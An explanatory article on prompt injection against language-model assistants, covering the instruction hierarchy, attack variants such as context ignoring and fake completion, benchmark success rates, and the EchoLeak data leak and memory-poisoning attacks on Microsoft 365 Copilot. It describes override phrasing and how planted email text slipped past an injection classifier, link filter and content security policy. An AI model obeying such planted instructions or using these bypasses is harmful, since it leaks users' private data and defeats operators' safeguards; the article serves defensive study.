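# How text in emails and documents overrides an AI system's instructions and weakens its refusals

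## How developer instructions and outside text reach the model together

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, only to write an instruction and leave it where the software will pick it up, such as in an email, web page or shared document. The model then follows the instruction as if the software's developer or user had given it. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, note that OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023.

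*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks an assistant to turn planning notes into a public announcement of a workshop. The notes include the starting time, 10 a.m., the venue, Room 3, and the organiser's private phone number, which the user wants left out. An outsider who can add one sentence to the notes might tell the assistant to print an unrelated word instead of the announcement, to change the time to 11 a.m., or to include the phone number in an otherwise correct announcement.

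A human assistant would usually see that the sentence came from someone other than the person who wanted the announcement. A language model often fails to act on that difference, in large part because of how the text reaches it.

### One sequence of tokens

A model's context window is all the text it reads before it answers. Damianakis and Psounis write it as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments that the application fetched from elsewhere, such as documents, emails, web pages and tool output. Text that neither the developer nor the user wrote is called third-party content. In the workshop case, s might hold the house style for announcements, u the request with its condition about private contact details, and d the notes.

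The application puts these parts into a list of messages and gives each one a role, such as system, user or tool. A chat template, which is a piece of formatting code, joins the messages into a single string and adds special markers to show where each one begins and which role it has. A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute the next one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. If the output is a call to a tool, the application runs the tool, appends the result as another message and runs the model again. An assistant that opens twenty emails during a task may therefore have text from twenty strangers in its context window.

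Role markers are ordinary tokens that mean something to a model only because of its training. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used model library, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two small open models that mark the user's turn with different tokens and perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. An older page, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, attributes the problem to the lack of a standard, because developers had trained their models on very different formats. Since a model learns the markers from examples, other things it learned from examples can outweigh them.

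In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role markers affect the way a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the marker around a given token from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the marker's effect on those activations. They then ran the probe on a real conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. For the passages where the model reasons to itself before answering, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed every marker and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as user text. The markers made almost no difference to the result, which depended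 almost entirely on how the passages sounded.

The same thing happened with text that sounds like a user's request but is marked as tool output, like the planted sentence in the notes. In three of the models, the probes still gave a probability of 79 to 88% that it was user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models do not internally preserve the boundary that the markers set. That is a strong conclusion, and the token-by-token evidence comes from a single open model of modest size, but it would explain why a model can obey an order on a web page.

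The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in December 2025. It compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for such text. Developers can instead detect injections, train models to put instructions first or highlight which text is data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's doubt that anyone will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

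### Who may give orders

Since the architecture does not rank the text, vendors define a ranking and try to train the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so an application's system prompt sits at the level OpenAI calls "developer". Damianakis and Psounis drew a similar ranking from several vendors' documents but warned that it is not a standard.

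| Where the text comes from | Level at OpenAI | Tier in Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's fixed rules | Root | Absolute |
| The provider's system messages | System | Full |
| The developer's system prompt | Developer | High |
| The user's message | User | Medium |
| The model's own earlier turns | No authority | Low or none |
| Tool output, documents, web pages, quoted text | No authority | None |

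OpenAI also sets default guidelines that rank below the user's instructions and that even a hint from context can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives examples of the firmest and most flexible rules. No user or developer can lift the rule against helping with a bomb, but a user who asks for a comic roasting should generally get one, despite a default against abuse.

Under the instruction hierarchy, system instructions outrank user instructions, and both outrank third-party content. It follows, as Damianakis and Psounis roughly put it, that text from a lower-authority channel must not by default override an instruction from a higher-authority one, however authoritative the text sounds, and an injection breaks this rule.

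OpenAI's rule against following instructions in documents is only a default, because people often want an assistant to follow them. A programmer who asks for a new feature expects a coding assistant to follow the project's README file, and OpenAI treats the user as having implicitly given the file that authority. Text also doesn't gain authority just from its position in the context window. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity whose postscript contains an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. The instruction is part of the user's message even though the user didn't write it.

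OpenAI advises the model to use judgement in such cases. It should ignore instructions that plainly have nothing to do with the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. In the workshop notes, the assistant should ignore the order to print an unrelated word. The change to 11 a.m. is harder to judge, because the notes are where the assistant should look for the time, and organisers do amend them.

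An attacker who could change the time in the notes to 11 a.m. would not need an injection, because the assistant would announce the false time just by following its original instructions. Gong and colleagues rule this out by letting their attacker add an instruction but not edit or delete existing text, so the true time stays in the notes and the assistant can still announce it.

### Injection and jailbreak

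In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. OpenAI gives the example of a car dealer's sales bot whose user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for a dollar. The request isn't dangerous and breaks only the dealer's rules. An indirect injection arrives in third-party content, like the sentence in the workshop notes, and the user is usually the victim.

Unlike an injection, a jailbreak targets the refusals that the provider trained into the model, and it can succeed even when there is no developer instruction to override. Damianakis and Psounis cite the "grandma" exploit, in which the user disguises a forbidden request as role-play with a fond grandmother. If the model has no system prompt, this is a jailbreak but not an injection. An attack can also be both, as when a sentence planted in a document gets an assistant to write something it would refuse to write for anybody.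 It is an injection because it arrives in outside text, and a jailbreak because it aims to get past the model's refusals.

Some researchers draw the line elsewhere. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public competition in attacking models, defines jailbreaking more broadly, as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting. Figures published under the two terms therefore don't always measure the same thing.

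### What an injection has to get past

A guardrail is anything meant to keep a model within limits. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) has a long list, from source labels and refusal rules to confirmation steps, restricted tools and checks on output. Most of these fall into a few kinds:

- rules in the system prompt, which are text in the same context window as the attack;
- trained refusals, which sit in the model's weights and apply whoever is asking;
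- filters, separate programs that scan what goes into the model or what comes out;
- limits on tools, where ordinary code fixes what the assistant can do, whatever the model writes.

An injection always has to override the user's request and any relevant system prompt rule already in the context window. Some developers also train their models to disregard orders in third-party content, and an injection then has to overcome that training too. It has to overcome refusals only if the attacker wants something that the model would deny to anyone. Even a model with flawless refusals would have no reason to object to writing "11 a.m." in an announcement. The phone number is more likely to trigger a refusal, since vendors do train models to protect private information, but it is mainly one clause in the user's request that forbids sharing it.

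When the operator runs a filter, the attack works only if the filter misses the planted sentence or the altered answer. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such detectors require extra computation and sometimes reject harmless inputs. This presumably discourages operators from setting them very strictly.

Tool limits differ from the other defences because no wording can override them. If the announcement assistant has no means of sending email, no sentence in the notes can make it email them to a stranger, though it can still print the wrong time. The other defences depend on a model or a detector classifying the text correctly. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* explains that labels and delimiters alone are not a complete security boundary, because trusted and untrusted tokens go through the same inference mechanism.

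### Context ignoring and context reduction

The crudest way to override the existing instructions is to tell the model to ignore them. Schulhoff and colleagues call this a context ignoring attack and define it as a simple instruction combined with another instruction to ignore the others. Kuka's *Context Ignoring Attack*, a page in a popular prompting guide, still used the term in 2025.

Context reduction, by contrast, has no settled meaning. Chang and colleagues use the phrase for a way of tracing the many routes into an application back to four regions of the context window. Here it means getting the model to give less weight to its existing instructions, so that the injected one looks like the relevant one to follow. The planted text need not mention the earlier instructions. An attacker might falsely write, for instance, that the assistant has already delivered the announcement and that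 a new task is due, a trick known as fake completion.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases within a set number of attempts, in which the attacker gets what he wants. Damianakis and Psounis state the attacker's problem formally. A judge gives a yes or no on whether the response R meets the objective O in violation of the rules in force, and the attacker looks for the injected text x that makes a yes most likely:

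sup over x of Pr[Judge(R, O) = true]

The probability is needed because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. No test can try every x. The average success rate of the injections in a benchmark cannot exceed that of the best possible injection, and may be far lower.

Gong and colleagues use a measure called ASR@3, which counts a test case as broken if at least one of three attacks on it succeeds. They exclude any deviation that the system also produced in a run without an attack, because an assistant that writes 11 a.m. in such a run has made a mistake that no attack caused.

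The choice of three attempts matters because the chance that at least one succeeds rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take p = 2%, which is about the share of distinct submissions that reached their goal in the two public contests that Damianakis and Psounis examined. Three attempts give about 6%, thirty-five give slightly better than even odds, and a hundred give 87%. Real attempts are not independent. Some targets may resist everything on a given list, in which case the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success. It understates that chance when the attacker sees how a defence responds and revises the attack. Ye and colleagues cite tests in which human attackers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect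 benchmark scores.

In the competition that Schulhoff and colleagues ran, the success rate depended heavily on which prompts were counted. Of the 560,161 prompts that contestants tried in the practice area, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 they submitted for scoring. The challenges and choice of models were the same, but people experiment in a practice area and submit what they have already seen work. A defender who knew only the 7.7% figure might have felt fairly safe, even though contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days.

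## The command to ignore earlier instructions

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) were among the first to measure how often a language model obeys an order to ignore its instructions. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and put attacks where the user's text would normally go. Each attack told GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to ignore the preceding text and do something else. In goal hijacking, the model had to print a sentence of the attacker's choice. In prompt leaking, it had to reveal the developer's prompt, which may contain business rules or details that help with further attacks. The model printed a hostile sentence up to 58.6% of the time and revealed the prompt up to 23.6% of the time.

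The order to ignore earlier instructions was only part of what made these attacks work. Goal hijacking succeeded 43.6% of the time when the order directly followed the developer's text, and 58.6% of the time when a ten-character separator came between them. The wording of the new request mattered even more in prompt leaking. GPT-3 printed its prompt only 2.9% of the time when asked to, but 12.1% when the attacker asked for a spell-check of the prompt, and 23.6% when the attacker made clear that the spell-check should replace the original task.

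The most capable version of GPT-3 was the easiest to hijack. Attempts succeeded 58.6% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the smallest version. This makes sense, because a model that is bad at following instructions will also be bad at following an attacker's.

In 2023, Schulhoff and colleagues ran HackAPrompt, a public competition that drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries and offered $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten challenges gave a model a task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and contestants had to make it output a fixed phrase or a hidden key instead. They could choose between GPT-3, ChatGPT and Google's FlanT5-XXL, and in the practice area their success rates against the three were almost the same. The organisers catalogued 29 techniques, including context ignoring, in which the contestant tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Some of the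 others don't use that command. In context overflow, the contestant pads the prompt with thousands of characters so that the model has room for little more than the target phrase in its reply.

### Joining the planted text to the data

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put the known attacks into a single notation. They treat a task as an instruction plus some data. The user's task has a target instruction sᵗ and target data xᵗ, and the attacker's task has an injected instruction sᵉ and injected data xᵉ. If f is the model and ⊕ means joining two pieces of text end to end, an application under no attack returns

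f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ)

An attack is an operation A that turns the target data into compromised data, x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ), so that the application returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) instead. The attack succeeds if the model does the attacker's task rather than the user's. The attacker cannot change sᵗ, and Liu and colleagues assume that he doesn't know its wording or which model the application uses.

In the workshop example, sᵗ is the request for an announcement without private contact details and xᵗ is the notes. If the outsider wants the assistant to print an unrelated word, sᵉ is the order to print and xᵉ is the word. Separating sᵉ from xᵉ is more useful when the attacker gives the model a larger task, such as classifying a message that the attacker supplies.

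Liu and colleagues describe five variants of the prompt injection attack, which differ only in what comes between the genuine data and the injected instruction. This can be nothing, a special character, a sentence telling the model to ignore its task, a false response, or the last three together.

| Variant | Compromised data x̃ | What the outsider adds to the workshop notes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | The order to print the word, directly after the last line |
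| Escape characters | xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | A line break, then the order |
| Context ignoring | xᵗ ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | A sentence telling the assistant to disregard its task, then the order |
| Fake completion | xᵗ ⊕ r ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | A false report that the announcement is finished, then the order |
| Combined | xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ | All of these additions, with a line break on each side of the false report |

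The naive attack relies only on the model's tendency to follow instructions in a text. Escape characters add a break in the layout, which often marks the end of one thing and the start of another. Some versions use control characters that imitate deleting the text before them. Context ignoring refers to the earlier instruction and tries to cancel it. Fake completion inserts a false response, because a finished answer in a conversation is normally followed by a new request. The false response can be a generic notice that the task is complete, but an outsider who guesses that the notes are for an announcement could write a short fake announcement instead.

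Liu and colleagues tested the variants on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, using each as both the user's task and the attacker's. On GPT-4, the average scores were 0.62 for the naive attack, 0.65 for context ignoring, 0.66 for escape characters and 0.70 for fake completion. The combined attack scored between 0.73 and 0.76, depending on the user's task.

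These scores measure how well the model did the attacker's task, not how often attacks succeeded, so a mediocre summary lowers the score even if the hijacking worked. GPT-4 averaged 0.76 when asked directly to do the same seven tasks. The combined attack therefore scored almost as high as a direct request, and even the naive attack scored about four-fifths as high. The order to ignore the task improved on the naive attack by only 0.03.

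The set-up probably helped the attacker. Liu and colleagues sent GPT-4 the target instruction as a system message and the data as a user message, which gave the injected text the same authority as a user's request. In an application that marks documents as tool output, the same text would in principle have no authority.

Across ten models, the combined attack worked better on larger ones, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and score. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, which is consistent with the earlier results on GPT-3.

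### Three small models in 2024

In *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, Chen, Li and colleagues (November 2024) compared the same five variants on small open models. They used 2,000 questions, each with a retrieved passage containing a planted instruction, and counted an attack as successful if the answer to that instruction appeared anywhere in the response. An attack could therefore succeed even if the model also answered the user's question, and under the naive attack the model usually answered both.

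| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, user's instruction repeated after the data | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.55% | 0.45% | 92.45% | 85.90% |
| Context ignoring | 53.35% | 9.35% | 95.90% | 91.10% |
| Escape characters | 88.25% | 49.55% | 100.00% | 81.70% |
| Fake completion | 75.30% | 7.30% | 100.00% | 95.25% |
| Combined | 86.00% | 21.25% | 100.00% | 92.30% |

On Llama 3 8B, adding an order to ignore earlier instructions multiplied the success rate of the naive attack, a plain planted sentence, by five. Adding escape characters, which have no meaning of their own, multiplied it by more than eight. Combining all the techniques did slightly worse than escape characters alone. The naive attack succeeded 85.90% of the time on the model's successor, Llama 3.1 8B, so a defender who had tested only Llama 3 8B might have wrongly concluded that a plain planted sentence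 was nearly harmless.

Repeating the user's instruction after the data lowered the success rate of every attack on all three models, though escape characters still worked about half the time on Llama 3 8B. Chen and colleagues then used the attackers' method as a defense. After the data, they added a command to ignore all previous instructions, followed by the user's original instruction. With this defense, none of the five attacks succeeded more than 1.35% of the time on Llama 3 8B. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the added text could write an injection to counter it.

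### Why a false report can beat an order

On Llama 3 8B, fake completion beat context ignoring by 22 percentage points, and on GPT-4 it had a smaller lead of 0.05. One plausible reason is that an order to ignore the user gives the model two conflicting instructions, and it may have learned which one ranks higher. A false report that the user's task is done removes the conflict. If the announcement is already finished, the model can print an unrelated word next without disobeying the user.

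Fake completion also resembles the conversations developers use to train chat models, where the assistant finishes an answer and a new request follows. Damianakis and Psounis therefore classify it as faking the conversation's structure, and context ignoring as manipulating the instruction itself. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker who knows an application's chat template can forge a more convincing assistant reply and user turn. The attacker may not always need the right markers, since Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

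The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Chen and colleagues also tested direct injection on 208 examples, where context ignoring succeeded against Llama 3 8B 74.51% of the time and fake completion only 64.90%. Their fake completion includes a label for the supposed response and another for the new instruction, so it tests both a visible break in the text and the false claim. Escape characters add a break but no claim, and they did even better against the planted instructions. Liu and colleagues come closer to testing the claim by itself, using a short notice of completion with no line break. On GPT-4 this notice beat the line break by 0.04, which is weak support for the explanation.

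The break may therefore matter at least as much as the lie on some models. An injection can also work without a break, by moving gradually from the document's subject to the attacker's.

### Whether the plain order still works

An order to ignore earlier instructions is easy to recognise, and a filter can look for it. For *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) wrote 250 attack prompts, 25 in each of ten categories, and tested them on filters protecting a simulated email assistant. A filter that searched for suspicious phrases let through 36% of the direct orders to ignore instructions, and the strictest filter let through 24%. For prompts containing a false report that the task was complete, the figures were 52% and 32%. Encoded or otherwise disguised text got through most often, at 84% and 76%.

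These figures measure only whether a prompt gets past a filter. The assistant in the study is a set of rules rather than a language model, and without a filter every prompt counts as a success. Each category has 25 prompts, so the difference between 24% and 32% is two prompts. Wang also reports 97.6% for disguised text combined with an emotional appeal, but the formula adds a bonus for combining methods, and without it the figure would be about 87%. The study claims that direct orders are effectively solved on leading models, but it didn't test any of those models.

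*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for testing attacks and defences on real models. Its attacker has more realistic aims, such as adding a phishing link or an advertisement to an answer, or falsely telling the user that a subscription has expired. A language model tailors each injected task to the document that will contain it.

The main target was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025. Across thirteen datasets and with no defence, the injected task succeeded on average 56% of the time without any wrapping. The combined attack, which added separators, a false report and an order to ignore earlier instructions, raised this to 72%. The wrapping helped most where the bare task usually failed. It raised the success rate from 17% to 59% when the model had to find the right passage in a long text, but only from 85% to 89% when it had to summarise government reports.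 An attack that tried ten ways of rewriting the injected task, and then revised it according to how the system responded, succeeded 99% of the time on average.

Geng and colleagues compared ten models on questions about short passages, using only injected tasks with no command to ignore earlier instructions. The tasks still succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5, 83% against Gemini 3 Pro and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were closely tailored to the passages, which may have made them look more legitimate than an order to print an unrelated word.

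Adding a false report and an order to ignore earlier instructions often made an injected task less likely to get past a defence. Against five of the eight defences that Geng and colleagues tested, the bare task got through more often than the combined attack, which includes both additions. PISanitizer, which removes suspicious text from the document before the model answers, let through 11% of the bare tasks and 4% of the combined attacks. The additions presumably give a defence more to recognise.

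One of the detectors in the 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues identifies injections by their ability to override instructions. The application first asks the model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows, and then gives it the document. If the model doesn't return the string, something in the document has probably overridden the instruction. The detector missed at most 12% of combined attacks for any of the user's tasks, but it did much worse with some simpler variants. When the user's task was grammar correction and the attacker's was to judge the sentiment of a text, it missed 76% of the context-ignoring attacks and 86% of the fake completions. Most of the missed attacks also hijacked the real task, so an injection that fails to override the test instruction can still override the user's.

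The largest of the three comparisons from 2026, Cui, Wu and colleagues' *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, also found that plain attacks do well. It combined 37 applications with 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of introducing them, for 143,745 queries. The prompts for 30 of the applications came from custom chatbots that people had built on OpenAI's platform, and the other seven came from the tasks that Liu and colleagues had used. On Llama 3 8B, the five simple variants succeeded 39.71% of the time on average, compared with 24.63% for the 16 more complex attacks, which were mostly elaborate role-plays and other jailbreak prompts.

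Cui and colleagues suggest that safety training has covered the complex attacks more thoroughly, and that the simple ones look more like something a user would type. Attacks also succeeded more often against the custom chatbots (32.04%) than against the seven laboratory tasks (11.86%), probably because a chatbot with a loosely defined job is more likely than a spam detector to mistake an injected task for another request from its user.

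The main models in this assessment date from 2024, and its average for simple attacks includes the naive attack and fake completion as well as the order to ignore. None of the three comparisons tested that order by itself on a leading model from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear how much it still adds against those models. It might even reduce the 70% success rate against GPT-5, if OpenAI's training has taught the model to treat the phrase as a warning sign. But an attacker doesn't need the order against a model that follows a bare injected task most of the time, and a defender who blocks only that phrase will miss many of the attacks that work.

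### Six ways to build an injection

Damianakis and Psounis offer a broader map of what attackers can do instead. Their survey presents PIAtlas, a classification that sets aside where the injection arrives and what the attacker wants, and looks only at how he constructs the text. They hold the request fixed and ask what else he could change to make a model comply. Their answer is six classes, which they divide into 34 techniques. In the workshop notes, with the unrelated word as the aim, the classes would look like this:

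- instruction manipulation changes the command itself, for example by adding an order to ignore the user's request;
- structural spoofing changes the apparent source, with a false system label or a report that the announcement is finished;
- obfuscation makes the command harder for a filter to read, by encoding it or putting it in another language;
- social engineering gives a reason to comply, such as a claim that the organiser needs the word urgently;
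- scenario framing changes the situation, perhaps by telling the assistant that it is playing a game;
- output coercion restricts the form of the reply, for instance to a single word, which leaves no room for a refusal.

The authors derived the six classes from a simplified account of the decisions a model makes before it acts on an instruction, and they call the number a working approximation. To check it, they went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications and found none that required a seventh class. They also collected attacks from twenty public datasets and had a language model label 4,663 templates, most of them written by benchmark designers. On a sample of 300 records, which also included some contest entries, the model's labels agreed closely with those of the survey's first author.

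The median template in this curated set combines two classes and three techniques. Only 38.3% of templates use a single class, 77% use one or two classes, and none uses more than five. Instruction manipulation appears in 99.2% of templates, partly because that class includes plain commands. Structural spoofing is the next most common at 35.3%, and obfuscation is the rarest at 5.4%.

These shares reflect what benchmark designers chose to write, and a single benchmark supplied 2,000 of the templates, so they can't be used to judge which constructions work best. They do show how narrow some tests are. The benchmark that grew out of Liu and colleagues' five variants covers only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing, so a defence that does well on it may never have been tested against encoded commands or made-up emergencies. Obfuscation, the rarest class in the curated set, was far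 more common in the public contest LLMail-Inject, where participants could see how a defence responded.

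## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an email that leaked data and a document that changed its memory

Perez and Ribeiro put their attacks where a user's text would normally go, so their attacker needed access to the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker without that access can plant instructions where the application will look for information. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this attack and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and it followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see.

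These individual examples don't show how often the attacks worked. Greshake and colleagues also predicted that once companies connected models to email, files and other software, assistants that read email would leak personal data, and injections would outlast a conversation by getting into an assistant's memory. Researchers have since demonstrated both attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for businesses. Greshake and colleagues also expected injections to give attackers a way into other systems. Damianakis and Psounis list two such exploits that vendors have confirmed, one that ran an attacker's code through GitHub Copilot and one that took over accounts through a browser with a built-in AI agent.

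Greshake and colleagues also predicted worms, injections that spread when an assistant copies them into the text it writes for other people. In 2026 Håkon Måløy, a data scientist, built one out of Word documents. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes how instructions hidden in one document made Copilot alter the file it was drafting and copy the instructions into it, so that the next person to use the new file would spread them further. When Måløy published the attack, 144 days after he began discussing it privately with Microsoft, it still worked despite the company's several attempts to fix it.

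### An email the employee never opened

The data leak is known as EchoLeak and catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and describes it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

Only employees can talk to their company's Copilot, so an outsider can't ask it for secrets directly. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds whatever seems relevant to the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. But an outsider can add to the material Copilot searches by sending the employee an email, which can turn up in the results even if the employee has never opened it.

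The attacker still has to get the email into the search results. Search systems like this usually turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one covering many routine workplace subjects. They assumed the search would split it into passages and that different passages would match different questions. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but it retrieved the email for questions on various topics. This design is weak because the search selects text by relevance, and an outsider can write text that is relevant to almost anything.

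EchoLeak is called a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or mention the message to Copilot. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study based on public documents, assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally for normal work. Ravia doesn't report how often Copilot retrieved the email, so the risk from any one question is unclear, but an attacker can wait while the employee asks more questions.

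### Instructions written for a person

Microsoft had trained a classifier to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by writing the email's instructions as if they were meant for the employee. The email never mentioned Copilot or AI. It read like routine office procedure and cited compliance as the reason for one request.

The email did not tell anyone to ignore earlier instructions. Reddy and Gujral believe that the classifier would have caught a crude version that addressed Copilot by name and included such an order. The order was also unnecessary, because Copilot was already using retrieved material to answer the employee's question, and the planted text only added something to that answer. Copilot could do what both the email and the employee asked, without a conflict that might have led it to put the employee's instructions first.

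This email is hard for a classifier to detect. Business email is full of instructions, most of them harmless and meant for people, so a classifier that looks for any instruction would block a large part of an ordinary mailbox. One that looks for instructions to an AI would miss this email. Ravia calls detection inherently difficult in such a case, though not impossible, and adds that developers have too few good examples of real injections to train on. Later tests by Geng and colleagues also suggest that such injections are hard to detect, since plain injected tasks often got past defences more easily than tasks with an added order to ignore instructions.

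### How an answer can carry data out

Copilot couldn't send emails or contact an outside server by itself, but the employee's browser would display its answers. If an answer includes an image, the browser automatically requests it from the address given, so the employee didn't need to click on anything. The address can contain other information, such as a password, which whoever runs the server can then read in the server's records.

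Microsoft's defences against this kind of leak included a filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a web page may load material. Copilot also normally names its sources, which could have alerted the employee to a strange email. The attack got past all of these as well as the classifier.

| Safeguard | What it was for | Why it failed |
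|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keeping planted instructions away from the model | The instructions seemed to be for the employee |
| Link and image filter | Removing outside addresses from answers | It recognised one way of writing an address but not an equivalent one |
| Content security policy | Stopping the browser from contacting unapproved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request |
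| Source references | Showing the employee where an answer came from | The email asked the reader not to refer to it, and Copilot complied |

The classifier and the source references both depended on how a model read the text. The other two safeguards were ordinary code, which no wording can override, but they failed because they were incomplete. The filter's developers had overlooked a notation, and the list of approved domains included a service that could forward a request to any address. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, another approved Microsoft service, but worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers kept looking until they found a service that didn't require this.

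Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection turned into a way to steal data from an AI system in real use. The programmer Simon Willison described it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He considers any system open to such a leak if it combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Ravia makes a narrower claim than Reddy and Gujral, that EchoLeak lacked the limitations of earlier demonstrations. In those, either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or the attacker could extract only very restricted data.

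### What could have leaked

The attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context window, including the employee's earlier messages, the emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the employee and the company. In the planted text, the attacker asked for the most sensitive item available and left Copilot to choose it. Greshake and colleagues had expected this too, having noticed that an attacker could often state a goal and leave the details to the model.

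The attacker couldn't browse the company's files at will, because an item had to be in the context window before it could leak. Confidential files could still leak, because if an employee asks Copilot about a confidential merger, it retrieves documents about the merger and may retrieve the attacker's email along with them.

Ravia calls the underlying problem an LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot had the right to read company documents that the sender of the email did not, and it acted on the sender's instructions. Ravia compares this with an older type of attack in which a program with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act on its behalf.

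Microsoft began to repair the flaw in the spring of 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, a month before public disclosure on 11 June. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and tells customers that they don't need to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. This blocks the route the researchers used to get data out, but it doesn't stop the model from following an instruction in an email.

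Reddy and Gujral also suggest a more basic change, which is to stop Copilot from using emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. This would block EchoLeak, but Copilot would also miss a new supplier's email about a delivery date unless the employee asked it to include outside messages. Among easier measures, they expect that labels on outside text would reduce the number of planted instructions the model follows but wouldn't reliably prevent a leak. They expect that strict rules about what the browser may load would reliably prevent one. They did no experiments, so these are informed guesses.

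The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. A lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence of this, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image in an answer that didn't mention the email. Microsoft, which runs the servers involved, could look for signs of an attack much more easily. As far as is publicly known, EchoLeak was only demonstrated against a live product and never used in an attack. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026) describes a later command injection flaw in Copilot that let outsiders obtain information.

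### The Einstein document

An EchoLeak email affected only the answers for which Copilot retrieved it. During 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot a long-term memory, on by default, that could store facts about a user, such as a preferred language, and apply them in later conversations. This made a more lasting attack possible.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found that a document could write to this memory. In one demonstration from Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, planted text made Copilot remember that the user was 102 years old and preferred to read Chinese. Copilot then answered English questions in Mandarin. The only sign of the change was a small notice that the memory had been updated. Planted text could also delete memories, which an attacker might do to hide evidence of the attack.

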